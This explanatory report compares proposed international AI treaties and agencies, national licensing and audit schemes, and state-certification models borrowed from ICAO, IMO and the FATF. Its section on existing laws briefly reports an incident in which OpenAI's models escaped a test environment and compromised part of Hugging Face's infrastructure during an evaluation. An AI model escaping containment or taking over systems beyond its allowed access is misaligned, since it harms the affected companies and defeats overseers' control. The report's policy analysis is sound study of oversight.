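# What Proposed International AI Treaties and Agencies Would Require of Joining States

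## The proposals and what joining means

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published about ten draft treaties and designs for international agencies that are concrete enough to show what a member state would have to do. They would put frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, under common rules. Some would require states to regulate AI developers to a shared standard. Others would halt the development of more capable AI until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades.

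None of the proposals is in force, and no state is a party to any of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals, noted that many existing international efforts rest on voluntary commitments or loosely worded principles. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conceded that the political will to adopt the draft did not exist, and they repeated this in the version published in a conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

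Several of the designs copy existing institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards for civil aviation and audits how well states oversee it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists states whose controls fall short.

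### Becoming a party

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually in two steps. A government first signs the treaty to endorse the text and signal that it intends to join. Ratification, normally after domestic approval, then formally commits the state. A state that did not sign can commit itself in a single step called accession. The obligations begin to apply when the treaty enters into force, often once a set number of states have ratified it. From then on, every state that has ratified or acceded is a party, and the rest are non-parties.

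*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) includes these steps in a draft treaty. Any state may sign before the treaty enters into force, and the treaty is also open for accession. It takes effect 60 days after a second state deposits its ratification with the UN Secretary-General. For a state that joins later, it takes effect 30 days after that state deposits its own document.

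The draft treaty needs only two ratifications to enter into force, and it does not specify which countries they must come from. Two countries with no AI developers could bring it into force, and it would then bind only them, leaving everyone who trains frontier models free to continue. The low threshold makes the treaty easy to start, but entry into force would be almost no evidence that it worked.

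The MIRI draft has a different gap, since none of the fifteen articles covered in MIRI's *Summary* deals with ratification or accession. Scher and colleagues schedule the first review conference for three years after the treaty enters into force, but don't specify when that happens. MIRI frames the text as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The gap is forgivable in an illustrative draft, since Scher and colleagues expect governments to renegotiate all of it. They also expect its contents to be split across several agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons: states agreed the IAEA's statute in 1956, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970, and the START arms-reduction treaty followed in 1991. A state could therefore join an inspection agency first and accept a limit on training years later,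 or never.

Taiwan does not fit neatly as either a party or a non-party. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so an agreement that excluded it would have a large gap, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for AI similar to the one Taiwan has for nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

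These treaties would bind states, but the organisations that train frontier models are mostly companies. Under the MIRI draft, a party promises to stay below the training limits itself and to permit no one within its jurisdiction to exceed them. To keep the second promise, a state needs domestic law and someone to enforce it.

### Training compute and FLOP

Almost every blueprint needs a way to define which AI systems it covers, and most use training compute, the computing power used to create a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of arithmetic steps. One NVIDIA H100, a chip that several drafts use as a reference, can perform 989 trillion of these steps a second at 16-bit precision. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 640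 years at that rate. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, used one ten-thousandth as much compute.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, whether a duty to report, a need for permission or a ban. Compute serves as a stand-in for capability and is not itself what makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues say they would rather set limits by capability, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the compute in advance. A fixed threshold becomes a less accurate guide to capability as algorithms improve, because each year developers need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. Proposals that use a threshold therefore also provide for revising it.

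The same figure can also mean different things in different texts. Miotti and Scher and colleagues at MIRI both place their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Developers train most large models at lower precision than 32 bits, and Miotti's definition, read literally, leaves it unclear how to count those runs. This is a small drafting problem, but a government would have to settle it before enforcing the limit.

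### Conditions, duties and benefits

An entry term is anything a state must do, accept or give up to join or to keep the benefits of membership. Entry terms differ in when they apply. An *admission condition* is a test that a state must pass before the other members let it in. The European Union, for example, requires a candidate country to bring its laws into line with EU law before it becomes a member. A *membership duty* begins on the day the state joins, whether or not its institutions are ready. A *certified benefit* is something the state receives only while an outside body finds that it meets the required standard.

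The blueprints that would ban or cap training impose most of their requirements after a state joins. Under Miotti's text, once the treaty applies to a state, it must prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ FLOP and the ban threshold. It must also report the location of its large concentrations of advanced chips and rehearse the emergency shutdown of a dangerous training run. Nobody checks beforehand whether the state has the staff or legal powers to do any of this. The MIRI draft has no such check either. Each party undertakes to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, and one of its duties under the agreement is to set up or empower the domestic agency that will enforce the research limits.

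Two other designs make some trade conditional on certification. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving firms and individual AI projects to national regulators. States could then refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and stop selling specialised hardware to that jurisdiction. Belfield's proposal restricts only the chip trade. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulation, and under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, a state without a certified regime could not import advanced AI chips.

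None of the three proposals written as treaty texts (Miotti's draft, the MIRI agreement, and the earlier draft treaty from which much of the MIRI text comes) requires a state to prove anything before it becomes a party. Belfield's certificate comes closest to a real admission test. A country that buys all its AI chips abroad would have to pass that test before it got almost anything of value. But the certificate controls chip imports, so a country that makes its own chips could fail and carry on much as before. Certification in Trager and colleagues has a similar limit, because the penalty for failing is lost trade.

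The MIRI draft also ties a benefit to membership, although it issues no certificate. Only parties may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and non-parties get no access to them. A state takes on the agreement's duties as soon as it joins. If it breaks the rules, the agreement's Executive Council can decide to take away its hardware. If it withdraws, it must hand over its large chip clusters or disable them.

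The prohibition treaties lack an admission test for good reason. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence built by one non-member would be a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. The NPT has 191 parties and counts as a success, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea withdrew. On their view, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed. Rejecting an applicant because its regulator is understaffed would then make no sense, since the applicant is more dangerous outside the treaty. Trager and colleagues, like Belfield, instead want assurance that a state's oversight meets a standard, which a certificate would not provide if every applicant received one on joining.

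Where duties start only on joining, a state can sign up, enjoy the standing of a member and do little, and the other parties will learn of it only through inspection. This is why verification takes up so much of the MIRI text. Certified benefits work only if the members hold something that outsiders badly want and cannot get elsewhere. Belfield argues that they do, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. This leverage depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of scarce chips. Belfield grants that his scenarios would be much less compelling if scaling stalled, algorithms became far more efficient, or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

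### The blueprints side by side

The August 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues is the earliest of the group and among the mildest. It aims to extend standards, licensing and liability to the international level. Much stricter proposals followed within months. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would move all advanced AI research into one secure facility and ban it everywhere else. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combined that facility with a worldwide cap on compute, so that its researchers could study safety without racing anyone. Miotti's treaty then put the cap into legal form and left the creation of an international agency to later negotiations.

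Tolga Bilge's Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, has a similar structure but different compute thresholds. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would handle models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could build a model above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2024, Bilge and Miotti wrote *A Narrow Path* with Dave Kasten and James Newport. It is a longer policy plan in which training compute is again the preferred measure.

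In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) starts instead from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. He argues that the United States and its democratic allies can use a lead in AI to advance global security and prosperity. Under this approach, political alignment in effect determines the leading members, and a state could not become one by improving its regulator.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025 grew out of the review by Scholefield and colleagues. It would permit development above a compute threshold, subject to audits of the models and of the developer's security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. Belfield's paper, which is dated September 2024 but reached a wider public in July 2025, adds a US-led public-private partnership to do the frontier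 training.

The strictest texts came last. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft treaty would create an international agency to prevent superintelligence and give every party a vote in it. The MIRI agreement of November 2025 keeps much of the draft's wording but puts the United States and China in charge.

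In the table, a dash marks a point that the comparison leaves open.

| Blueprint | Date | Instrument | Main demand on states | Kind of entry term | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | August 2023 | International organisation | Regulate AI to an international standard | Certified benefit | Import bans on goods; limits on hardware exports |
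| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation (Bilge) | 2023 | Treaty | Leave models above 10²³ FLOP to a joint laboratory | Membership duty | – |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis) | October 2023 | Research consortium with a moratorium | Give up advanced AI development outside the consortium | Membership duty | Advanced development illegal worldwide |
| Global compute cap (Miotti) | November 2023 | Treaty | Ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Membership duty | No trade penalty; suspected dangerous projects reported to the UN Security Council |
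| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport) | 2024 | Policy plan | Regulate by training compute | Membership duty | – |
| *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe) | July 2024 | Allied coalition | Use a shared lead for security and prosperity | Political choice of partners | – |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | March 2025 | Treaty | Submit large models to audits and possible pauses | Membership duty | – |
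| Four institutions (Belfield) | July 2025 | National rules, agency, chip agreement, joint project | Run a certified regime for frontier AI | Certified benefit | No imports of advanced chips |
| Book-site draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It) | 2025 | Treaty with an agency | Prevent superintelligence; put AI chips under supervision | Membership duty, with chip access for parties only | No access to AI chips; force as a last resort |
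| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | November 2025 | Agreement led by the US and China | Ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP; declare chips; restrict research | Membership duty, with chip access for parties only | No access to AI chips; sanctions, and force as a last resort |

The table's ten rows make the field look broader than it is. Miotti or Bilge worked on four of the designs, and the last two are nearly editions of the same text. When several designs make the same demand, it may only be because a few people have kept proposing it. The precise figures deserve even less weight, at least in the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses and expect further study to change them.

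## A national authority to license and oversee AI development

A state that has promised to control what AI systems companies train needs legal power over those companies and a public body whose staff can understand what developers show them. It also needs a criterion for which projects this body examines, and penalties large enough to matter to some of the world's richest companies.

The designs differ most in when the authority can act. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a covered model. Under an audit regime, the developer can start without permission, and the authority intervenes if it finds a serious problem. A duty to notify is weaker still, because the developer only has to tell the authority what it plans. Licensing can itself take many forms. For example, an article in Lawfare notes that a state could issue a single licence before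 development begins, with conditions that last through training and deployment.

### Legal powers and a trigger

The Institute for Law & AI, in *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, considers a US regime that would license AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier systems. It expects a comprehensive version to require substantial new legislation, which could be years away. Until then, the government has to rely on its existing powers.

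On June 2, 2026, a US executive order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to let developers ask whether an unreleased model qualified for oversight. Within weeks, the government had used this voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to order the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Commerce Department lifted the order within weeks, and the Law4Startups newsletter *US lifts Anthropic license requirements* reports that managing foreign users' access at scale had proved unworkable.

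A government without a licensing law can still use export controls to delay a model's release. But export controls govern who gets access to a product, and are poorly suited to deciding whether a company should train it. A state that promised other states that it would oversee training would need a law written for that purpose.

The law also has to define which developers it covers. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, treats a compute threshold as a filter that should lead to further scrutiny but never determine coverage by itself. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) would attach duties to large developers instead of individual models. A regulator could then supervise a company between training runs, including its internal testing, but would need another way to decide which companies are large enough to cover.

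### Belfield's four phases

Belfield based his scheme on duties that existed in 2024. One came from an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the scheme no longer has a basis in US rules. Another state could still follow the scheme's four phases, each of which starts as a duty to inform the government and becomes stricter over time.

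In the first phase, a developer tells the government that it is planning a frontier training run. Later, it must also submit a risk assessment, which might be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the run is acceptably safe. The developer would describe the capabilities it expects the model to have, how it will prevent the model from being stolen, and how it plans to test it. Independent assessors could then review the case. Eventually, the regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The developer could not start the run unless it showed that the risks were low enough.

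The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, a template from AI:FAR, also provides for an internal risk assessment, an auditor's review and a report to the national regulator. A developer would seek permission for a high-risk model from either the regulator or a recognised peer-review process.

The second phase concerns security, because later controls would not apply to a stolen copy of a model. Belfield uses a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. When he wrote, no company had reached SL3, the level at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states, and he thinks companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach it, though few countries have agencies that could provide that help.

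In the third phase, data centres report how customers use their chips, and auditors check the reports. Belfield describes one method, from a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, in which the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what work it is doing. Eventually, inspectors could visit data centres to compare the usage reports with the hardware and look for tampering.

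In the fourth phase, the regulator decides whether a developer may deploy a model. The developer first shares its own safety tests, then AISIs and other outsiders run theirs. The regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield would also have evaluators test models during training, which might catch problems earlier.

The main penalty for a company that refuses oversight is that a government could stop it from accumulating the chips for another frontier training run. Belfield considers the burden on industry light because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

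Belfield would tighten each phase as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous, but the scheme's weak point is that he gives no test for when a state should move from notification to approval. Two members of a treaty could both claim to follow the scheme while one required approval before every run and the other only collected notices.

### Three licences in ControlAI's scheme

*A Narrow Path* would move faster, starting with institutions and laws that countries should adopt immediately. It says these would prevent superintelligence for 20 years if carried out correctly. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, sets out a licensing scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments. Each country would turn its AISI into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

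A developer would need a *training licence* for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4. It would have to present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting down a system that became too dangerous. Cloud providers and data centres would need a *compute licence* if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks, which banks use to verify clients' identities. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an *application licence*, which would be approved automatically if the product did not make the model significantly more capable.

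The compute licence would cover much smaller operators than the training licence. At 16-bit precision, about 100 H100 chips can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. Running at full speed, they would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Many universities and ordinary cloud companies would therefore need a licence for equipment that could not realistically train a covered model on its own. Even without counting application developers, ControlAI's regulator would oversee many more organisations than Belfield's, which would deal with a handful of very large companies.

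ControlAI would also ban some capabilities in models of any size. Developers could not build systems that surpass humans at general tasks, escape their designated environment or improve other AI systems, nor could they build any system without a safety case. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licences and face criminal prosecution, and the regulator could delete its systems. An AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

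The bans would be hard to enforce on models below the threshold. Developers need no licence to train these models, so the regulator would have no file on them and would have to discover violations some other way.

### Audits under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that relies on audits and has no licensing requirement. AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold above which audits apply, decide how to calculate it and revise it when necessary. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. It makes no exception for an international laboratory, unlike several of the other designs.

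The model audits would consist of evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. AISIs or other public bodies would carry out the most sensitive tests, because these require more than *black-box* access, which only lets a user type requests and read the answers. With full *white-box* access, auditors can examine the numerical weights that make up the model, watch its internal activity and retrain it to see what they can make it do. *Grey-box* access falls between the two.

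Private firms accredited by an official body could do the security and governance audits. A security audit would examine how well a developer protects its premises, code and weights. A governance audit would cover its procedures for assessing risks and its *safety culture*, a nuclear industry term for whether an organisation actually puts safety first. The IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff, and AI auditors could do much the same.

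The treaty would change the role of AISIs. The British and American institutes have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they had no power to stop either model. In ControlAI's British version of its plan, the UK's AISI would become a regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ControlAI says the government has already promised to change the institute from an advisory body to a statutory one. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, instead wants the AISI to be independent and to work on the science of testing, international standards and support for outside assessors, without becoming a regulator. Making an AISI a regulator involves a trade-off, because developers have often shown their models to AISIs voluntarily and may be less open with an institute that can halt their work.

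### One training run under the Conditional Treaty

Suppose a company in a member state wants to train a model well above the threshold in its own data centre. Under ControlAI's scheme, it would have to apply for a licence. The Conditional Treaty's provisions include no application process and no explicit duty to announce the training run. Cloud providers must report how much compute their customers use, but this company does not use a cloud provider. The authorities might notice its chip purchases or electricity use, or the company might tell them.

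A state would have a better chance of detecting large-scale training if the company rented its computers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that providers already have most of the information needed to tell such training from other work and to estimate how much compute it uses. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that providers also verify their customers' identities. Neither measure covers a company that trains on its own computers. A duty to give prior notice, like the one in Belfield's first phase, would cover such a company.

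Next, accredited private auditors examine the company's security and governance. The treaty does not specify whether they must finish before training starts, what happens if the company fails the audit, or who chooses and pays the auditors. If the company does, an auditor hoping to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

Once training begins, the AISI or another public body tests the unfinished model at intervals that the AISI has approved. The AISI may also require a safety case showing that risks stay below a quantified level. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator, whose goal for new reactors is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, the UK's AISI had published only a first sketch of a safety case, which covered offensive cyber capabilities.

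The draft is least precise about how to decide whether development may continue. It says AISIs "should be convinced" that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the state has to ensure a pause only if AISIs determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the AISIs. If tests leave an AISI unconvinced but unable to show that the model is dangerous, the developer has failed the first standard but may continue under the second. Present testing methods will probably produce this result in most cases, so the draft would need to specify which standard applies.

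If the AISI finds an unacceptable risk, it cannot stop the run itself. The state must do that, and it needs a domestic law that lets it order a company to halt. The treaty also refers to AISIs in the plural but has no voting rule for when they disagree, such as when the host country's institute is satisfied and a foreign one is not. The foreign institute may have lacked full access, since this kind of testing can require a security clearance from the host country. Scholefield and colleagues expect AISIs to recognise each other's results, which would leave the host's institute with most of the practical power.

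The provisions provide for a pause but set no deadline for the AISI's decision, no appeal for the company and no rule for when training may resume. They also don't require a separate decision on release, so a model that passed its last test in training could apparently go on sale.

### What existing laws require

The European Union and two American states already regulate frontier developers, mostly through duties to test, publish and report. The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a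 company does not need its permission to start training one.

The reporting duty had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. But OpenAI did not report another incident, involving RubyGems, and the Institute thinks this may be partly because it is unclear what the Act counts as a serious incident. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, so a regulator that checked models only before release could have acted too late. The Conditional Treaty's audits during development would at least involve the AISI earlier.

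California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, report on new models at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News (October 2026). The state can use registration to identify developers, but not to block their new models.

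| Scheme | Trigger | Before training starts | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Notice, then a risk assessment, and eventually approval | Regulator can refuse a run or a release |
| ControlAI | 10²⁵ FLOP for training | Training licence | Board can shut down a model |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Set by AISIs | No explicit filing | State pauses the run after AISIs find unacceptable risk |
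| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice once the provider knows it will cross the threshold | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No permission | Fines, but no power to halt training |

In mid-2026 OpenAI proposed a federal system based on the state laws. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), Congress would turn SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then pre-empt the states. A stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of an AISI, would become the government's leading evaluator of frontier models. The plan would give the United States much of what Belfield's early phases and the Conditional Treaty's audits need. The United States would still have to add the power to refuse or halt a training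 run, which developers have the most reason to resist.

### Too few people who can judge a model

Most states have nobody who could tell whether a frontier model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China has no official equivalent, although other researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work. If a treaty required every member to build its own testing institute, perhaps 180 governments would have to compete with one another and with AI companies for a small group of specialists.

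If Belfield is right that frontier training involves five to ten companies, most member states would have very little AI development to judge, and only the few that host those companies would need a full team. The rest could rely on accredited private auditors or accept another institute's results. Scholefield and colleagues also report a proposal for regional AI safety institutes, which several states would share. These arrangements seem to suit a country with no large data centres. They work less well for a country that attracts a foreign developer with cheap electricity, because it would suddenly have a frontier training run on its territory and no experience of overseeing one.

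Regulators are short of reliable tests as well as staff. The UK's AISI, among the most experienced institutes, has acknowledged that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. Small changes to the wording of a test can alter the result, and testers cannot think of every way a model might cause harm. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, adds that a poor score is easier to interpret than a good one. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably won't help anyone build a bioweapon, but one that answers them well may still be useless to an amateur in a laboratory. He suggests tests that policymakers would find hard to dismiss, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can do the laboratory work with a model's help.

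Even without reliable tests for dangerous models, a national authority could find out which training runs are under way, check whether a company protects its model weights, and make it prepare for an emergency. For now, those parts of the blueprints are much better supported than any promise that an AI safety institute (AISI) will recognise a dangerous model.

### Regulators and national champions

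A national regulator works for a government that may have strong reasons not to stop its leading AI company, which can bring it tax revenue, prestige and military advantage. ControlAI calls for independent regulators, yet the British version of its proposal places the AISI under the department that also promotes the technology industry.

Other industries give some reason to worry. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors.

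A related complaint is that licensing could benefit large companies in general. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology, suggests that lobbying for licences can itself be seen as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that frontier regulation would leave full access to powerful models with a few established companies, which would then know more than the governments trying to control them. Belfield's high threshold partly answers the complaint about capture, because a start-up that cannot afford a frontier run faces no new burden. The complaint applies more strongly to ControlAI's compute licence. White-box audits would narrow the knowledge gap by letting the public authority see much of what the company sees, if it has people who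 know where to look.

Neither answer helps when the government itself wants the company to win. It could issue a licence despite a bad safety case or tell its AISI to declare itself satisfied, and penalties would be useless because the same government imposes them. Formal independence would offer little protection in a one-party state, and perhaps not much elsewhere if ministers regarded the company as vital to national security. Outside inspection is more promising. China's nuclear regulators are not independent of the Communist Party, but IAEA inspectors work alongside the national authorities there. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. An AI inspectorate would need enough access to check the national authority's work. Otherwise, foreign governments would have to take the host government's word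 that its company had passed.

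## Certifying states or certifying developers

An international body can check whether a national regulator is doing its job in two ways. It can examine the regulator, by reading the laws, counting the staff and asking how it responded the last time a company broke the rules, or it can examine the companies directly. The International AI Organization (IAIO) proposed by Trager and colleagues would take the first approach and certify *jurisdictions*, meaning states and other territories that make their own AI rules. It would cover only civilian AI. Belfield's International AI Agency would monitor companies and data centres itself.

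### The International AI Organization

This plan starts with national regulators. Those in the leading AI states would help other countries set up similar agencies, exchange technical experts with them and work out common minimum rules. A group of aligned states would then found the IAIO. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start it and use trade to draw in the rest. The founders might not need a treaty, since each member would enforce the certificates through its own trade laws.

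The IAIO would write standards for data centres, AI companies and the national authorities that oversee them. It would need the companies' help, because most people who understand frontier models work for a few private firms. To stop the firms from writing their own rules, Trager and colleagues want a board that includes technical experts, civil society, states with frontier developers and states without them. The board could reserve some seats for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. A UN agency would be harder to run because the interests of the Security Council's permanent members diverge more on AI than they did on aviation or atomic power.

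An applicant would have to show that it had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which the law would require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. They give 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of where model licensing might begin, the same figure at which Miotti and the MIRI draft would ban training altogether. The IAIO would probably also judge results, following the FATF, which rates countries on eleven outcomes as well as on their written rules. Trager and colleagues do not list the outcomes for AI.

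A certified state could sell AI goods in other members' markets, but it would not be entitled to their specialised chips. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for importing chips, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons. A country could still refuse to export chips to a certified state that it regards as a rival.

The certificate would last as long as the state stayed in full compliance. The proposal contains no procedure for revoking it and no rules on who would propose revocation, how long the state would have to fix the fault, or whether it could appeal.

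Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO inspect national regulators and leave the inspection of developers to those regulators, mainly to protect developers' secrets. To test a frontier model properly, an inspector may need to know how the developer built it, and they think an international inspectorate with that knowledge would probably spread it. They also expect a national authority to respond to violations faster than an international body would, especially one that had to refer cases to the Security Council, as the IAEA does.

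The one exception is that the IAIO would monitor companies for any state that asked, because many states could not afford a technical agency of their own. The state would still impose any penalties. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, argued for outside inspection by comparing his agency to a company that inspects lifts, since a sign saying that the owner of the house had inspected the lift would be less credible.

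### Three bodies that already audit states

ICAO has audited countries' oversight of aviation safety since 1999. Its auditors work through a list of questions about whether the state has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise its airlines and airports. They mark each answer satisfactory or not, which gives the state a percentage score. They do not test aircraft. According to ICAO (2025), 187 states had undergone an audit by the end of 2024. Their average score was 67.71%, and 133 of them scored 60% or more. When auditors doubt that a state can properly supervise part of its industry, ICAO can declare a *significant safety concern*. Nine of these remained open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

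ICAO leaves it to national regulators, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to ground airlines. The FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

A country's audit score can rise quickly, but it can also fall. Nigeria's rose from 70.23% to 91.45% in 2026, as Omobola reported in the newspaper *Vanguard*. In ICAO's comparison of audit scores for 2022 to 2024, scores rose in 25 cases, by about 11 points on average, and fell in 17, by about 17 points, so the total gains and losses were almost equal. A good result can therefore go out of date, and a senior official interviewed in ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), a newsletter about the audits, wants ICAO to explore time limits on old results.

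Fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began, even though traffic has grown. ICAO credits several safety efforts for the decline, and its figures do not isolate the effect of the audits.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits how well states apply its treaties. These audits became compulsory in January 2016, and IMO has completed a first round covering 168 states, or 94% of its members. IMO cannot punish a state that does badly, but other countries can detain that state's ships or refuse them entry to port. The audit teams combine IMO staff with officials nominated by member states, according to IMO (2023). A similar audit system for AI would need to recruit auditors from the same small group of specialists as national regulators do.

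The FATF relies more on public embarrassment. After an evaluation, it can put a country with serious weaknesses on a *grey list* if the country agrees to fix them, or on a *black list* if it does not cooperate. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

Grey-listing does not legally restrict any transaction, but banks abroad may become more cautious about dealing with the country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows. Other studies found little or no effect, partly because they used annual data, which cannot separate the effect of a listing from everything else that happened that year. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of listing by comparing financial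 flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and combined this with a longer-run estimate that controlled for many other economic conditions. It found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies. Countries that came off the list recovered only 40% to 70% of what they had lost.

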